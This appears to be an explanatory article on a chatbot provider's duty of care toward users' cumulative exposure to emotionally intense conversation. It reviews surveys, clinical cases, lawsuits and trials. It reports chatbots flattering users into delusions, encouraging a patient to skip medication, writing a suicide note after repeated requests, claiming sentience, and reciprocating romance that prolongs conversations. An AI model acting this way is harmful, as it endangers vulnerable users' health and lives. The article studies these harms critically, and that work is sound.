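# Duty of care in chatbot design: limiting and monitoring users' cumulative exposure to emotionally intense conversation

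## What duty of care and cumulative exposure mean for a chatbot

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to the people one's actions affect. Drivers owe it to other road users, and doctors owe it to their patients. Whether a company owes it to its chatbot's users has become a practical question, because many people now have long, repeated and emotionally charged conversations with programs such as ChatGPT and Replika, and some of them have come to harm. Cumulative exposure is the total of a person's interaction with a chatbot over days or months, counting time, frequency and intensity. It matters to a duty of care because a company can hardly take reasonable steps against a harm that builds up over months if it doesn't know how much exposure a user has had.

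### Harm that no single message contains

Most chatbot safety rules apply to one message or one reply. For example, a filter may block a reply that contains instructions for self-harm, or add a crisis line number. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, the psychosis researcher Morrin (2026) points out that mental health benchmarks also largely grade single replies, and that newer tests with several messages tend to stop at five exchanges. Harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

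Suppose a woman going through a divorce writes to a chatbot every night for six weeks. The replies are warm and mostly sensible, and a reviewer would pass any one of them. By the sixth week she sleeps four hours a night and no longer answers her sister's calls. Morrin describes harms that can occur without any overtly unsafe text: compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people, and attention that narrows around the chatbot. Morrin compares judging only the output to offering an alcohol programme only to drinkers who are already visibly jaundiced.

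People can come to rely on a chatbot for emotional support without noticing. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who used chatbots at least weekly for emotional support, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with work, study or planning and moved on to personal matters without deciding to. "I don't think I actually realized it was happening," one of them said. The study cannot show how common this pattern is, because it was small and the researchers chose people who already used chatbots this way. But the accounts suggest that a company would miss much of the emotional use of its chatbot if it asked about it only when people sign up.

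Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) make a similar criticism of content moderation in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*. Moderation developed around posts that others can see and report, whereas companion chatbots work through private, persistent exchanges in which harm rarely comes from a single message. Morrin still regards checks on single messages as essential for acute hazards, such as a request for a method of suicide.

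### The legal idea and the design practice

In common-law countries such as England, Australia and the United States, a person who sues for negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the defendant owed the claimant care. Courts look at whether the kind of harm suffered was foreseeable and whether the two parties had a close enough relationship. Fraser and colleagues note that legal standards tend to be higher for those who benefit from other people's reliance on them, which would put a company that sells companionship by subscription at a disadvantage. Breach means that the defendant did less than a reasonable person in its position would have done, given how likely and serious the harm was and how burdensome a precaution would have been. What the company knew matters a great deal. Its conduct is harder to defend if its own data show hundreds of users writing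 through the night than if it never had reason to look.

Causation means that the breach brought about the harm. Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the breach. Damage means a loss that the law recognises. Death and physical injury qualify, and a diagnosable psychiatric illness generally does too, but ordinary unhappiness usually does not.

Causation is the hardest element to prove when harm is gradual. The woman in the example was in distress before she opened the chatbot, and may have used it more because she was getting worse. Removing any one reply would probably have changed nothing. Fraser and colleagues, who want legislators to impose an open-ended duty of care on companion chatbot providers, concede that the known deaths and breakdowns do not establish a general causal link. They treat these cases as warning events that reveal plausible mechanisms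 of serious harm.

As a design practice, duty of care borrows the standard of reasonableness and applies it before anyone has a claim to bring. It comes down to five tasks:

- Foresee: work out who might come to harm from prolonged use, and by what route, before the product reaches them.
- Measure: keep enough of a record to notice when a person's use is heavy, intense or changing.
- Limit: restrict the amount or the intensity of use where there is good reason to.
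- Respond: decide in advance what the chatbot and the staff behind it will do when warning signs appear.
- Check: find out whether the safeguards helped, and whether they hurt anyone.

The practice only loosely matches the law. A company could do all five and still lose in court, or win without doing any of them because the claimant cannot prove causation. The practice is still useful because it gives designers specific things to do, which the four elements of negligence do not.

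### Terms for the amount and kind of use

People use words such as "session" and "conversation" interchangeably, but designers who confuse them will build safeguards that limit or monitor the wrong thing. The examples below all concern the woman going through a divorce.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | One message and its reply | She writes that the lawyer rang today, and the chatbot asks how the call went. |
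| Conversation | One thread of turns | She returns to the same thread about custody on three evenings. |
| Session | One unbroken period of use | On Sunday she writes from 11 pm to 2 am, moving between two threads. |
| Intensity | How emotionally charged or relationship-like an exchange is, apart from how long it lasts | Ten minutes on whether anyone will love her again are more intense than two hours on a budget spreadsheet. |
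| Cumulative exposure | The total of a user's interaction over days or months, counting time, frequency and intensity | In March she uses the chatbot on 26 nights, for 40 hours in all, mostly to talk about the marriage. |
| Emotional reliance | Use of a chatbot for emotional needs to a degree that displaces relationships, obligations or wellbeing | She stops phoning her sister because the chatbot is easier to talk to. |
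| Sycophancy | A model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user whatever the merits | She describes a quarrel in which she was plainly unfair, and the reply assures her that she did nothing wrong. |

A limit on conversation length doesn't prevent a long session if the user can open a new thread. Even a limit on each session does little to reduce cumulative exposure for someone who comes back every night.

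Intensity and amount also need separate treatment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied the two independently in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user, through warmth, humour, simulated emotion and talk about itself, and whether people used it once or every weekday for four weeks. They also assigned some participants to personal topics and others to British policy debates. Intensity can therefore come from the subject or from the chatbot's manner, and a deployer has far more direct control over the manner. The trial found that relationship-seeking models increased attachment even as people's enjoyment of them faded.

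Researchers often use "reliance" to mean something milder than the definition in the table, which affects how to read published figures. Kirk and colleagues measured it by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used information it had given them. Their main measure of attachment was separation distress, meaning how sad people felt when conversations ended. Someone could score high on both and still have a full life with friends. Displacement is the part of emotional reliance that matters most for a duty of care, but a chatbot's records are less likely to show it than any other part.

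### Who builds the chatbot and what it is for

A developer trains the underlying model, and a deployer offers a chatbot to users. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. A small firm that licenses a model and gives it a name, a face and a personality is only a deployer. Most of the practical duties fall on the deployer, because it holds the accounts and message history and decides whether the chatbot remembers users or messages them when they have been away. Responsibility for sycophancy is harder to assign, because sycophancy comes largely from training and a deployer that did not train the model can only partly correct it.

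A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is built for ongoing social or romantic interaction. It typically has a persistent persona, remembers personal details and expresses affection. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, serves many tasks, but people also use it for emotional support, so the two categories overlap. Fraser and colleagues observe that many of the most serious known incidents involved general-purpose assistants, and they want regulation to cover both. The surveys show that a duty of care limited to products marketed for companionship would also miss most of the people affected.

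### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed its 2,028 participants, who matched the UK adult population on census characteristics. In the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support, including about 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants accounted for 68% of this use, and AI designed for companionship for 5%. Younger people were more likely to have used AI this way, and heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely. The respondents had all agreed to talk to a chatbot for a month, so they may have been keener on the technology than UK adults in general, but 4% of UK adults would still be roughly two million people.

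Newer figures, mostly for the United States, vary a great deal with the question asked. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. The share getting emotional support is twice as high among adults under 30, as the title of Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* indicates.

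Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a May 2026 survey, reports a much larger number. It classifies 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", a broad category that includes anyone who had used a language model for amusement in the past six months. The detailed answers come from 1,000 of these users, whom the polling firm YouGov selected after interviewing more than 4,000 adults, as Newsday reported. Half of the 1,000 agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. That is about 13 or 14% of all US adult internet users, which is not far from Pew's one in ten.

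The British third and the American tenth are not evidence that the British confide in chatbots more, because Kirk and colleagues asked about any social or emotional use in a year, while Pew asked about narrower purposes one by one. The trend is clearer than the level of use. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (July 2026) described growing use of AI for personal support and advice among people in Britain who already use such tools. Use may be even higher among young people. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people in several parts of the world, and 33% said they had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), though respondents may have understood "companion" in quite different ways.

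### Comfort and harm in the same conversations

Discouraging all of these conversations would take away something most users say helps them. Among the Imagining the Digital Future Center's respondents, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after interacting with AI, 65% said they feel comforted, and 16% said they feel worse. But some also said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much (35%), wants to keep them talking (27%), or makes them feel less in touch with reality (15%). Because 77% and 35% add up to more than 100%, at least some respondents must have reported both feeling better and too much agreement.

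Feeling better after a chat is weak evidence of being better off, and someone who is losing touch with reality may be the last to report it. The wider public is more doubtful than users are. In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who turn to them with loneliness, while 19% said they do more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*. These are opinions about other people, so they don't show how chatbots actually affect anyone.

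The interviews by Vecchione and colleagues show why a chatbot can both help and harm the same person. Participants valued the immediate replies, the low cost and the absence of judgment. They also described dependency and one-sided validation, and many kept using chatbots despite knowing about these problems. One could not pay $200 for therapy, even after a therapy service offered a lower rate. Others did not want to wear out their friends with complaints. Vecchione and colleagues warn that apparent over-reliance may reflect other support that had failed or never existed. If they are right, a blanket limit on heavy use would most harm the people with the fewest alternatives.

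A safeguard can therefore do harm by intervening too much as well as too little. Morrin compares a chatbot's abrupt refusal to continue with a psychotherapist leaving the room when the conversation turns difficult. The supporting evidence comes from psychotherapy, where imposed endings are associated with poorer outcomes, and from crisis lines, where a dropped call can interrupt someone who was calming down. Morrin accepts that none of this evidence proves any particular chatbot rule harmful. Milder measures also carry a risk, since a user who finds constant interruptions intrusive may leave, perhaps for a product with no safeguards. For the woman who writes every night, a lockout at midnight might help her sleep, or it might remove the only company she has at that hour. The number of messages she sends would be the same in either case.

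## Identifying the harms documented after long chatbot use

The harms reported after long chatbot use fall mainly into four types: delusions and mania, suicide and self-harm, emotional reliance, and withdrawal from other people. A delusion is a belief that does not change when evidence contradicts it. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with very little sleep. The types overlap, since someone who believes a chatbot is a conscious partner has a delusion and probably also relies on it emotionally.

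The evidence varies in strength. In a clinical case report, doctors have examined the patient and followed the recovery, but each report covers only one or a few people. Psychiatric records cover many patients, with only a few words on each. Chat logs preserve what both sides wrote, but usually come without a medical history. Court complaints may quote such logs, but lawyers pick the quotations to win a case. Press accounts range from a relative's memories to a reporter's reading of a complete log.

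| Harm | Best evidence among documented cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions and mania | Case reports by doctors, sometimes with a transcript; psychiatric records; chat logs | Drugs, lost sleep or earlier illness in most of the detailed cases |
| Suicide and self-harm | Psychiatric records and chat logs; court allegations and press accounts of individual deaths | Nobody knows what the person would have done without the chatbot |
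| Emotional reliance | Chat logs and one-off surveys | A single survey cannot tell whether distress or reliance came first |
| Withdrawal from other people | Remarks in case reports and family accounts | Usually a detail in a case about something else |

Delusions and psychosis are behind many of the headlines, but they are the harms with the least research. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality in which delusions often occur. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 3,137 articles and kept 119. Of these, 36 dealt with emotional dependence on chatbots and only seven with delusions or psychosis. The rest were general discussions of risk (32), studies of chatbots as mental health support (29) and work on over-reliance in thinking and study (15). These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, not how common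 each harm is.

### Two clinical cases

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next week he grew euphoric, slept about five hours in six nights, and had long, intense conversations with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that it had a link with AI that someone ought to study. His partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department.

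He later gave the doctors a transcript of the conversation, which starts with questions about how mushrooms could "unleash" his potential and moves on to fame, wealth and whether he had created a parallel universe. ChatGPT sensibly advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But most of what it wrote encouraged him. One reply read, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT answered that people with mania usually lose insight, and treated his question as a sign of strength.

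The clearest harm came in the hospital, where the patient refused the antipsychotic olanzapine, partly because of the chatbot's advice. He was too unwell to make a valid decision about admission, so doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, received medicine for sleep, and had a care plan that included the words "no ChatGPT". His sleep returned to normal within two weeks and his grandiose ideas subsided. During a later six-week stay in a private unit, he stopped taking olanzapine and still recovered.

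Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The ban on ChatGPT coincided with medication, sleep and abstinence from drugs, so it is hard to tell from his recovery whether the ban helped. His refusal of treatment is easier to trace to the chatbot, because the transcript contains the advice and he gave it as a reason, although people in a manic state often refuse medication anyway. He later wrote, "I started ignoring all advice from my family, friends, and doctors." He also put the same prompt into a different language model and got a suggestion to speak to a doctor.

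*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) also describes a case centred on treatment. A 19-year-old man with a history of social anxiety believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved them. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed paliperidone, another antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved only a little, and his parents reported that he was becoming secretive.

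A peer-support worker gained a man's trust and learned that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which he described as "the only person that understands me". When he worried about his medication, the chatbot repeatedly endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The medication may have seemed to fail because he wasn't taking it regularly.

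The team switched him to a long-acting injection so that he no longer had to decide each day whether to take his medication. They told him that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, without arguing about whether it was right, and spent four weekly sessions explaining how language models work and why they tend to agree with people. Together they wrote a safety plan in which he would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use the chatbot only for brief supervised tasks, and seek support in an in-person social anxiety group. Over about three months, he came to hold his delusions less firmly and used the chatbot less.

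This patient was already psychotic before conversations with Noah came to fill his evenings, so the case is evidence that a chatbot can interfere with treatment, not that it can start a psychosis. The injections could also explain his entire recovery. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas observe that his stability closely followed his acceptance of the injections, and mention his lack of insight as another possible reason for the missed doses.

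*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) gathers other reports. In one, a 26-year-old woman came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative after about two sleepless nights using GPT-4o. She had a history of depression and anxiety and was taking stimulants, and her symptoms returned when she came off her medication and kept using AI. Not all the reports involve long use. A 60-year-old man, for example, developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning after a chatbot gave him bad information about replacing table salt.

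Abesadze and colleagues refer misleadingly to "35 clinical cases". The 35 are publications, including reviews, opinion articles and studies of many patients.

### Danish psychiatric records

Case reports can't show how often staff in an ordinary psychiatric service come across such problems. Olsen and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched more than 10 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently, settled their disagreements, and judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use.

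Eleven of the 38 patients had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating problems, which are not among the four main types of harm. Aarhus University's *New research* lists the same three problems as the most common. The smaller groups included patients with mania, compulsions, depression and anxiety, but Olsen and colleagues withheld the exact numbers to keep patients from being identified. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness.

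Thirty-eight out of 53,974 is about 0.07%, but the true rate of harm could be higher, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "Replika" or "an AI". It could also be lower, because the two readers asked whether chatbot use potentially contributed to symptoms, and a patient could meet that test even if the chatbot had made no difference.

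### Chat logs from 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied fewer people in much more detail. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up and reinforce a false belief. The researchers obtained logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm, some of them through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages but the average was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations makes up much of the data. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

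The team drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain. Codes for users' messages include suicidal thoughts and isolation, and codes for the chatbot's include claims of sentience and encouragement of self-harm. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash. The model read each message along with the three before it and scored how well a code fitted, from 0 to 10. The researchers set the threshold at seven for most codes, but at nine for codes about harm, to reduce false alarms.

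They then labelled 560 messages without seeing the model's answers, and the model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57. The human raters scored 0.61 on a similar measure of agreement with one another, so on average the model did almost as well as another person might have. It did far worse on some codes, such as whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, where kappa was 0.08, barely better than chance.

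Two of the researchers also read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts, so more than a third of the violence flags were wrong. This check removed false alarms but could not recover messages the model had missed.

In the 19 logs, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of its messages, and claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2%. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. All 19 logs contain delusions partly because the researchers excluded logs that showed none.

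Chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Within three messages of a user expressing suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot validated their feelings in 59.6% of cases. Moore and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how often it encouraged the violence: 17% in the results section, 33.3% in a figure caption and a third in the introduction. With 82 messages, that is the difference between roughly 14 cases and 27. In the same caption, the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence is 16.7%, which rounds to 17%, so the results section may give the discouragement rate by mistake. A third is probably right, but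 anyone who cites the study should mention the inconsistency.

Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for longer after certain kinds of message, which is the finding most relevant to a duty of care that concerns cumulative exposure. They estimated that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Both estimates allow for how far along the conversation already was.

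Romantic replies may keep people talking. But users who are already absorbed are more likely both to declare love and to keep talking, so the romance could be a sign of engagement rather than its cause. To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary the chatbot's manner deliberately, as Kirk and colleagues did in their trial.

### Emotional reliance and withdrawal from other people

All 19 users in these logs expressed a friendly or romantic bond with the chatbot. Moore and colleagues also give inconsistent counts of the users who expressed romantic interest, 19 in one place and 15 in another. The chatbots often responded in kind. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

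Affection for a chatbot is not in itself emotional reliance, and chat logs seldom show what the chatbot has displaced, such as dinner with friends. Case reports show this better because doctors also talk to families. Shah and Morrin's patient wrote that his attachment to ChatGPT had pulled him further from human relationships. Abesadze and colleagues summarise a series of three autistic people, aged 14, 17 and 30, who used chatbots heavily and withdrew from family and friends. Between them they suffered mania, severe depression and self-harm, and one died by suicide.

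Surveys cover many more people in less detail. Diel and colleagues conclude that dependence on chatbots correlates with symptoms of poor mental health. Abesadze and colleagues include a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students in which those who depended more on chatbots had higher depression scores. Depressed students may have turned to chatbots for relief, dependence may have deepened their depression, or both.

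Morrin suggests that withdrawal, lost sleep and compulsive use may come before a more obvious breakdown. If so, they deserve attention even when they look mild. The evidence for this order is mostly retrospective, since families usually reconstruct the events after the crisis.

### The deaths of Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (Raine and Raine, 2025), they allege that he began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant within months. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and numbness, and in December he wrote that he found the thought of suicide calming. They allege that ChatGPT later discussed methods with him, sometimes adding crisis resources, and urged him to hide his intentions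 from his family. They also allege that it told him his brother had met only the version of him that he let others see.

BOOM's *A Deadly Companion* summarises the lawsuit's figures on his chatbot use. By March 2025 he was allegedly spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. Messages flagged for self-harm allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. If these figures are right, his exposure and the warning signs increased together, and OpenAI held data on both.

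OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT about having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI objects that the family quoted only selected excerpts. The company filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check either account against them. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot could recommend help 100 times and also send the replies that the parents describe.

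Sophie Rottenberg's story comes from her mother and her chat log, as her family did not sue. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, moved in with her parents in late 2024 as her mental health declined. She died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, a close friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT. Her mother gave them to NPR, the US public radio network.

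Most of the log concerns recipes, job applications and other everyday tasks. But she had also used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, and she told it she was having suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a list of steps that included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling 988, the US crisis line. It refused twice to write a suicide note for her, but wrote one when she asked a third time.

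Her mother believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided in someone and might be alive. That fear is reasonable, but the log can't show whether it is true, because people often hide suicidal thoughts for other reasons, including the shame that her mother now recognises. A criticism from the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, is easier to check. She thought ChatGPT answered the daughter's requests but did not necessarily respond to her state of mind. It never explored why the daughter wouldn't tell her therapist.

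Both families were surprised. Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), told a US Senate committee, "We had no idea Adam was suicidal or struggling the way he was." When the family opened his phone, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media. Sophie Rottenberg was seeing a therapist who did not know that she was suicidal. In each case, the company running the chatbot had information that the people closest to the user lacked. It is harder to say whether and how the company should have acted on that information, but it could hardly rely on families to notice first.

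### Why such cases give neither a rate nor a cause

People appear in this evidence because something went wrong. Moore and colleagues recruited users who reported harm, lawyers bring cases they think they can win, and doctors publish on patients who seem unusual. None of these sources includes a comparison group of similar people who used chatbots as heavily and came to no harm. The flattery in the 19 logs might be equally common in those people's logs. Selection can also hide benefits, because someone who calls 988 at a chatbot's suggestion and then recovers rarely becomes the subject of a news story or a court case.

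The number of people exposed is also missing. MPR News cites 900 million ChatGPT users worldwide. If they died by suicide at about 9 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average, roughly 81,000 would die that way each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A few dozen deaths after heavy use therefore cannot show whether chatbots raise the risk. A 1% rise would mean about 800 more deaths a year, but a collection of individual cases would not reveal it. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent does not measure this risk either, because it counts people in distress whether or not the chatbot harmed them.

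Most of the people in the detailed cases were already vulnerable because they had taken drugs, were sleeping very little or had an earlier mental illness. Everyone in the Danish records was in contact with psychiatric services. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who became convinced over three weeks with ChatGPT that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, had no earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but some vulnerable people have never been diagnosed. Earlier illness weakens the claim that a chatbot caused a breakdown, but a deployer still has to take precautions, because any chatbot with millions of users will have many who are ill.

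Illness can also lead to heavy use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, find it equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which then worsens their condition. Mania makes people talkative and keeps them awake, so a manic person with a phone will probably send many messages however the chatbot replies. Someone in despair at 3 am may open a chatbot because nobody else is awake. "AI psychosis" is a provisional label, not a diagnosis, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review of how patients use language models, concludes that reports of it cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. To establish that, researchers need to measure people's health before heavy use begins and follow them over time, or randomly assign different amounts of use.

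## What studies over weeks and months show about amount and intensity of use

Several research groups have followed chatbot users for weeks or months, some using random assignment to separate a chatbot's effects from the traits of the people who choose to use it. Most found small average effects among adults who talked to a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day. They have learned more about how the chatbot's manner affects users than about how the amount of use does, because they have rarely assigned people to different amounts.

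### Setting a chatbot's warmth like a dose

Kirk and colleagues built their trial around a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can have one without the other, as with a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes but still craves them. A company that tracks only how often people return to its chatbot can't tell whether they return because of liking or wanting.

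To control how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, the team used a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a language model's behaviour in a chosen direction. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers collected pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and personal, the other formal and detached. They then trained a vector *v* that made the warm reply more likely when they added it to the activations at one layer, and less likely when they subtracted it. In a conversation, the activations *h* at that layer become

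*h* + λ*v*

where λ (lambda) sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as it normally would. The trial used five settings from −1, the coldest, to +1, the warmest, on Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters.

The study steered its models rather than using the simpler method of instructing them to "be warm", because users can persuade a model to disregard its instructions. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but moved steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

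The vector also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. People who talked to a warmer chatbot were therefore also talking to a more sycophantic one, and the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Of the 2,028 UK adults who joined the four-week arm, 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person a value of λ, a type of topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and 86.5% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two arms, so comparisons between one session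 and a month of sessions are weaker evidence than comparisons within each arm.

After the first session, people rated the warm models (those with λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the cold models on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the warm models a little and had come to like the cold ones more than they did at first. They never found the warm models more helpful than the cold ones.

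Separation distress, the measure of wanting, showed the opposite pattern. It was six points higher with warm models over the month, and it rose by about two points a week in every group, slightly faster with warmer models. Much of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The measure is a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and someone might agree with it partly because an enjoyable paid study is ending.

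Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI. 44% did, with odds about twice those in the single-session arm. Warm models did not produce significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. But people who had used warm models were about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, an effect that did not appear after a single session.

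Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. Ordinary ups and downs in ratings would put some people in this group by chance, so the difference between conditions matters more than the 23%. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. This is a difference of about four percentage points, so most of the people who showed the pattern would probably have done so with a cold chatbot too. Among people who also discussed personal topics, there was one additional case for every 11 people.

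Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, so more warmth did not always mean more attachment. Toning down an extravagantly affectionate character could therefore make users more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at λ = 1 to the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. With only five settings tested, the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28, closer to the peak than to Llama's normal behaviour.

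Warm models slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score for wellbeing, depression, anxiety and some aspects of loneliness (estimated difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). They had no detectable effect on social health either.

These results rule out anything larger than a very small average effect, but only for light use. Participants who kept to the schedule talked for at most three and a half hours over the month. Adam Raine allegedly spent more time than that on ChatGPT in a single day. Rare, severe harms may also not show up in an average. If a chatbot caused a breakdown in one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would probably not include any cases.

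### Personal topics and memory

The effects of personal conversations changed over time in much the same way as those of warm models. People found personal conversations more engaging than policy debates at first, but the difference disappeared over the month. Reliance was higher with personal conversations, and the gap grew from seven points in the first week to ten in the fourth. Some of this gap may come from how the team measured reliance, since a debate about UK policy gives people little advice to act on.

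After a month, the people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect a missed benefit more than a direct harm, because the policy group improved by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the single-session arm, while the personal group stayed about the same. However, that comparison was not randomised. The confidence interval given for the 0.09 figure also runs from 0.08 to 0.25, so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

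Memory made little difference. The chatbots with memory received written summaries of earlier conversations. Participants noticed, rating the AI's memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 without it. But memory did not affect how much they enjoyed the conversations or how healthy they were, and it made the AI seem only three points more like a friend. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with warm models rated them 13 points more personalised than those with cold models rated theirs. A deployer who switches off memory without changing the chatbot's manner may therefore achieve little, at least in the first month. The trial was too short to show the effect of a year of shared history.

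### Minutes a day in a ChatGPT trial

The best-known result on amount of use comes from a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

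Participants chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from one minute to just under 28. At the end of the trial, those who talked for longer were lonelier, socialised less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, after the researchers adjusted for starting levels. The associations were small, with coefficients for daily time of 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5).

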